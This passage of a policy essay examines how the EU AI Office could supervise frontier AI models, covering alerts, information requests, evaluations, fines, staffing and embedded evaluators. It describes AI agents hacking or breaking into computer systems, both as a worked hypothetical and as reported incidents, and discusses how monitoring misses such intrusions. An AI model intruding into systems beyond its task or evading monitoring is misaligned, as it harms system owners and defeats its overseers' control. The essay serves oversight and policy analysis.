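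Oddly, Article 93 attaches no such condition to its harshest measures. A withdrawal has to be "necessary and appropriate", as does every other measure in the article. A court would presumably expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for a safeguard. Withdrawing a model also takes it away only from customers, so the developer's own staff could go on using it.

The AI Office plans to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use formal powers only if these talks are not sufficient, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The talks began in 2025, so many developers already know the officials who supervise them.

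### One warning on its way up

Suppose the owners of nine computer systems in four EU countries report in one month that an AI agent tried to guess their passwords. The traces point to one model, which has systemic risk under the Act. Nobody outside the company knows how many hours its agents ran that month, so outsiders can't calculate the rate of incidents per hour.

An alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the developer. The nine reports would be enough, with an explanation of why they seem to involve the same model. A simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members, has to agree, according to Springflod's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, which reproduces the relevant regulation. This makes it hard for a few alarmed members to set off an investigation, but it could also delay a warning while 31 people with other jobs read the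 evidence. If the panel needs company data to decide, it can ask the Commission to request them.

The AI Office then sends an information request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office could ask for the figures on the indicator sheet for agents: hours worked, confirmed episodes and the share of planted attempts that the developer detects. The developer replies that it confirmed four episodes that month and has never planted any attempts. It therefore missed at least five of the nine episodes that outsiders reported, and it has no way of knowing how many more there were.

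That answer helps to justify an evaluation, because the office can't assess compliance without knowing how much the developer misses. The alert is a second ground. The office consults the AI Board and writes a decision that specifies the access it wants. Testers then give the agents 300 ordinary tasks near decoy systems, with no instruction to hack anything. The agents break into a decoy in 12 runs, or 4% (95% confidence interval 2.3% to 6.9%, Wilson's method). The developer's monitoring detects five of the 12.

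The Act does not say how much evidence makes a concern "serious and substantiated". Twelve break-ins during ordinary tasks are much better evidence than twelve during a hacking exercise, because the developer can't blame the testers' instructions. The nine original reports also matter here because they indicate that the behaviour occurs outside the test. In talks with the office, the developer might offer to cut its agents off from outside systems until it detects 95% of planted attempts. The Commission could make that promise binding and close the case.

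A fine requires evidence about the company's conduct. The 12 break-ins show that the model misbehaves, but even a careful company can build such a model. An engineer's message warning that the monitoring missed intrusions, followed by a manager's decision to postpone repairs, would count as evidence. The Commission could also fine a company for giving misleading answers about a model that turned out to be harmless.

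That message might be hard to obtain. AP reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff, but Mondaq describes interviews and inspections of premises as powers over certain AI systems, such as a chat product that a developer builds on its own model. For the model itself, the office has to rely on information requests and any whistleblower who comes forward.

### Time limits and the emergency route

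The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the procedure for fines. The developer first gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, but they may not share other companies' secrets with their client. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

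These safeguards are reasonable for a penalty, but agents could break into many computers in the meantime. The regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can order these measures only after an initial finding that the developer has broken the law, so it cannot use them against a dangerous model whose developer has complied with every duty. It would have to rely on Article 93 instead. That article requires an evaluation before the Commission requests safeguards against a systemic risk, but its wording does not require one before the Commission requests a restriction or withdrawal.

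According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so a lawyer would first ask when the developer released the model behind the nine intrusions.

### The first requests

Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that can't be right, because Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) and Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) both reported the requests on 26 August.

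Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the office had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models, physically and electronically, from theft by people or by an AI. The office also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

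More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. Mätzler writes that only developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says more than 30 companies sent replies about safety and security, which probably merges the two groups. Mätzler's version fits Euractiv's account better.

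Some leading developers may have received no safety questions. Virkkunen said that the Commission had left out companies with which it had been in close contact in previous months. This saves everyone work, but a company takes less legal risk by giving a vague answer in an informal talk, because the Act's fine for misleading information applies to answers to formal requests. The office also loses the chance to ask every developer the same questions and compare the answers.

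The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 101, a developer that doesn't answer a request can face a fine, but Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before imposing one. Arab48 stresses that the letters are not findings of a breach.

On 11 October, 48 days after sending the letters, the Commission was still reviewing the replies. That is slightly longer than the roughly 46 days between OpenAI's first missed warning sign in May and the break-in at Hugging Face. A slow first round is understandable when the office is learning what to ask. But companies are likely to answer the topics Virkkunen listed by describing their practices, and such descriptions take a long time to read and are hard to compare. A table of figures in common units would be quicker to check and would show which companies had no figures to give.

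### How many people can do the work

Published staff numbers for the AI Office seem to conflict, partly because they count different groups. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen, replying to a member of the European Parliament, said the office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in the AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people on 28 July. The Swedish news site Dagens PS reports a total of about 145 staff and cites an estimate by the AI researcher Théophile Touzet that about 35 of them supervise the most powerful models. AP's figure of 38 refers to people joining the office as a whole, so adding it to the others might count the same people twice.

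Dagens PS also reports that the work will probably require more than 150 people. This also seems to be Touzet's estimate, and the article doesn't explain how he reached it. A rough calculation suggests there is a staff shortage, even if the exact number is a guess. If ten of the safety unit's 40 people can work on evaluations, and each evaluation takes five people three months, the unit could complete eight a year. If ten developers each released four major versions a year, the office could evaluate one release in five. The contractors from the EU tender would add capacity, but staff would still have to direct them and judge the results.

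The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announces about 40 additional contract posts during 2027, if the budget allows. They are mainly for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, and include roles for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technical specialists. Even if all 40 went to the safety unit, it would have only about half the 150 people in Touzet's estimate.

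The hiring conditions will put off some good candidates. Contracts run for one year at first and for six at most. Applicants need EU citizenship and a working knowledge of a second EU language, and they must pass a standard selection test. Dagens PS blames slow recruitment largely on rigid pay scales that can't match what AI companies pay. The scientific panel, which includes experts from the United States, Britain, Canada and China, lets the office get advice from people it couldn't employ.

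The six-year limit may do the most harm. Evaluators would have to leave just when their experience of how developers' tests go wrong is most useful, and the developers are among their most likely next employers. Permanent posts for a core of evaluators would probably help more than a larger number of short contracts. The office does have a Lead Scientific Adviser, who Verdict reports is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

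### Authorities with other strengths

Britain's AI Security Institute has its own testing software and has published results on several companies' agents, but it has no statutory powers. If a developer refuses to provide a model, the institute can't fine it or keep the model off the market. This lack of power may also be useful, because a company may show more of an unfinished model to testers who can't punish it, just as pilots tell NASA things they would hide from the FAA. But this works only while the company wants to cooperate, and the company that most needs testing may well be the least cooperative.

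The US federal government also relies mostly on agreement. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models in cooperation with their developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as Forbes reported in *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs*. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it, though a company that did so would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure.

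An external auditor also can't replace an evaluator. An auditor could confirm that a company reviewed every alarm within a day, as its own rules required, but that would not show whether the alarms caught most intrusions or whether a day was soon enough. To learn that, an evaluator has to test the monitoring and compare the result with a standard the company didn't write.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, has compulsory powers. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The FTC can pursue a company that deceives customers about a product's safety. But it has no agreed limit on dangerous capabilities to enforce, so a company that was honest about a serious risk might have little to fear from it.

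American states can sue, but the penalties are small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would hardly matter to a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. Under the AI Act, a company with annual revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Of all these authorities, the EU has the strongest combination of powers over frontier models, but its AI Office has not yet shown that it can test them as well as the British institute does.

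### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Placing qualified outside evaluators inside the developer can make scarce expertise go further. The European Commission calls this embedded evaluation. The evaluators get employee-like access to the developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Ordinary outside testers send questions to a finished model, whereas embedded evaluators could watch how the developer trains it, read its monitoring alarms, and ask an engineer why nobody stopped a test.

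In September 2026, Dario Amodei used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit Anthropic, which he heads, to accepting such evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same month to match the commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Six METR employees began work at Anthropic in October. These steps are a start, but each company still chooses its evaluators and can presumably end the arrangement.

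The AI Office plans an online workshop on the method in January 2027, and its list of questions shows that much is still unsettled. On access, the Office asks whether evaluators should see internal-only models, training data, logs of internal use, monitoring systems and incident records. It also asks about advance notice of new training methods. Notice would help because a new method could make a model's written reasoning harder to follow, which would weaken monitoring that depends on reading it. An evaluator who heard of the change a month early could measure how well the monitoring worked before and after it.

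The office also asks whether access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term. Continuous access seems best, because a company that expects evaluators in the first week of each quarter can postpone its riskiest experiments until the second week. Daily averages are better than year-end figures for banks for the same reason.

Disputes over scope are likely, as OpenAI's one-week limit on the Hugging Face investigators suggests. When evaluators find a reference to an earlier alarm, someone needs the authority to decide whether they may follow it up. In Europe, the AI Office would be the obvious choice. If a developer refused to answer a question that the Office judged relevant to compliance, the Office could formally request the information.

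The office may already have similar access in its own right. Under the regulation of July 2026, an evaluation can cover source code, model weights, the servers that run the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the work. The main difference is that the Commission must justify each evaluation under Article 92 and set out its conditions, whereas embedded evaluators are already there when something unexpected happens.

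### Independence and the right to publish

When the European Commission appoints outside experts for an evaluation, it must consider their ownership, managers, staff and resources, and any contracts they have had with the developer concerned or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. The experts declare their interests, protect confidential information and stay independent throughout. A developer may object to an expert, and the Commission can end an appointment if serious doubts arise.

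It is sensible for now that the rule does not automatically exclude anyone. Few people have evaluated a frontier model from the inside, and most of them did so under an agreement with a developer. A strict ban on such ties would leave the office with evaluators who were independent but had never done this work. The office could tighten the rule as more people gain experience.

The office is also working on a way to score evaluators for qualification and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that 19 organisations discussed the office's proposal at a workshop in July 2026. The office wants evaluators who know the field they are testing, such as biology or computer security, and who are free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. It chose the participants partly for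 their experience in evaluating models, so some were presumably commenting on rules that will later apply to them. It would be hard to write good rules without these organisations, but users of AI models and independent auditors should have a say too.

The January workshop may also discuss safeguards for embedded evaluators, such as cooling-off periods and rotation. A cooling-off period stops evaluators from taking a job with the developer soon after their placement ends. Rotation replaces evaluators before they come to see the company's staff as colleagues and become reluctant to report their mistakes. But evaluators need months to learn a company's systems, so rotating everyone at once would waste much of that effort. Replacing a third of the team every six months would be a reasonable compromise.

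Developers and evaluators will probably disagree most about publication. The AI Office asks what evaluators may publish about their methods, findings and evidence, and about the access they received or were refused. It also asks on what grounds a developer could remove or delay material. A developer has good reason to remove the details of a working attack, but no comparable reason to hide that it removed something. If an evaluator reports that monitoring caught 60% of planted intrusions, and the developer has deleted a paragraph about the method, readers need to know whether that paragraph would change their view of the result.

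Evaluators should always be free to tell the AI Office what they have found, even if their contract with the developer limits what they can publish. Otherwise, they could discover a serious danger and spend weeks negotiating with the company's lawyers before reporting it to the only authority in Europe that could order interim measures.

### Cost, competition and secrets

Many companies will complain first about the burden. Their engineers have to answer questions and prepare access instead of improving the product, and a small developer has fewer people to spare. The maximum fine is also larger relative to turnover for small developers. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million, which is 15% of turnover for a company that earns €100 million a year. Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate, but a cautious board will still take the maximum into account.

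Supplying information should cost a developer little, since one that monitors its agents properly already has most of the figures. A delayed release could cost far more, but Article 92 does not require a developer to stop selling a model during an evaluation, so the ordinary procedure need not delay a release. The office could reduce the burden further by asking for the same table each quarter, which companies could fill in automatically, instead of asking new questions.

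Competitiveness is a harder problem. If European supervision is stricter than anyone else's, developers might release their best models later in Europe, and European firms would have to compete without them. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, also told Dagens PS that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. The Commission can reduce that risk by treating developers alike. Borak reports that its first requests went to companies in Europe and Asia as well as the United States. Equal treatment won't persuade a government that objects to any fine on an American company, and the office may have to accept some retaliation for enforcing the law.

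Developers also worry about leaks. A model's weights may have cost hundreds of millions of euros to produce, and a thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards. The Commission's experts must have proper security before they start. The office should usually go further and test a model on the developer's servers, so that the weights never leave them. The rules allow this, because the Commission can request access to the servers on which the model runs.

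Under the regulation, the Commission can require a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This protects secret test questions, which the developer could otherwise read and train the next model on. But developers also use logs to notice when somebody is copying their weights. An encrypted log that the two sides could open only together would protect both interests, and they could open it if a leak occurred.

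### Who chooses what to look at

Supervisors can become too close to the companies they supervise. An embedded evaluator who hopes for another contract may soften a finding without being asked, and an official whose six years are nearly over may avoid annoying a future employer. It would help if evaluators weren't paid directly by the company they examine. Drug companies pay fees that help maintain the FDA's Sentinel System, but they don't hire the analysts who study their products. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund, and the AI Office could assign the evaluators.

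News coverage can also skew a regulator's priorities. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission must resist putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. Recent events give her some support, since the first requests followed several widely reported hacking incidents, and on 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping control, how well people can monitor them, and AI that improves itself.

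Agents had broken into real companies that summer, so it made sense to discuss those break-ins first. The copyright requests show that the office was also working on less dramatic subjects. Still, a small unit can easily spend a whole year on whatever went wrong last. It could reserve a quarter of its evaluations for risks it chose before the year began, based on pathways to harm rather than the news. Manipulation would be a good candidate, because a successful campaign might produce no incident that anyone recognised.

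### Could companies do it themselves?

Some would leave monitoring and response to the developers, who have the logs, the best engineers and the ability to switch off an agent within minutes. An authority has to write to them and wait. A company also loses business if its model attacks a customer, so it has its own reason to prevent attacks. An authority could do harm by making engineers fill in forms during an incident. Outside testers make mistakes too. In an exercise run by the British institute, agents reached the live internet.

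These are good reasons for developers to do most of the monitoring, but not for leaving it unchecked. In both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents had done. Such failures can happen without company secrecy or bad intentions, because people under pressure to finish a test tend to decide that an alarm is probably nothing.

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose better monitoring would delay a release by a month and prevent €50 million of damage, of which €45 million would fall on other people. If the delay costs the company €20 million, the company gains by releasing on schedule without the better monitoring, although society would lose €30 million overall. A regulator can change that calculation only if it finds out that the monitoring is inadequate. It could plant its own test intrusions, read a random sample of closed alarms, and investigate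 further wherever its results differ from the company's, without repeating all of the company's work.
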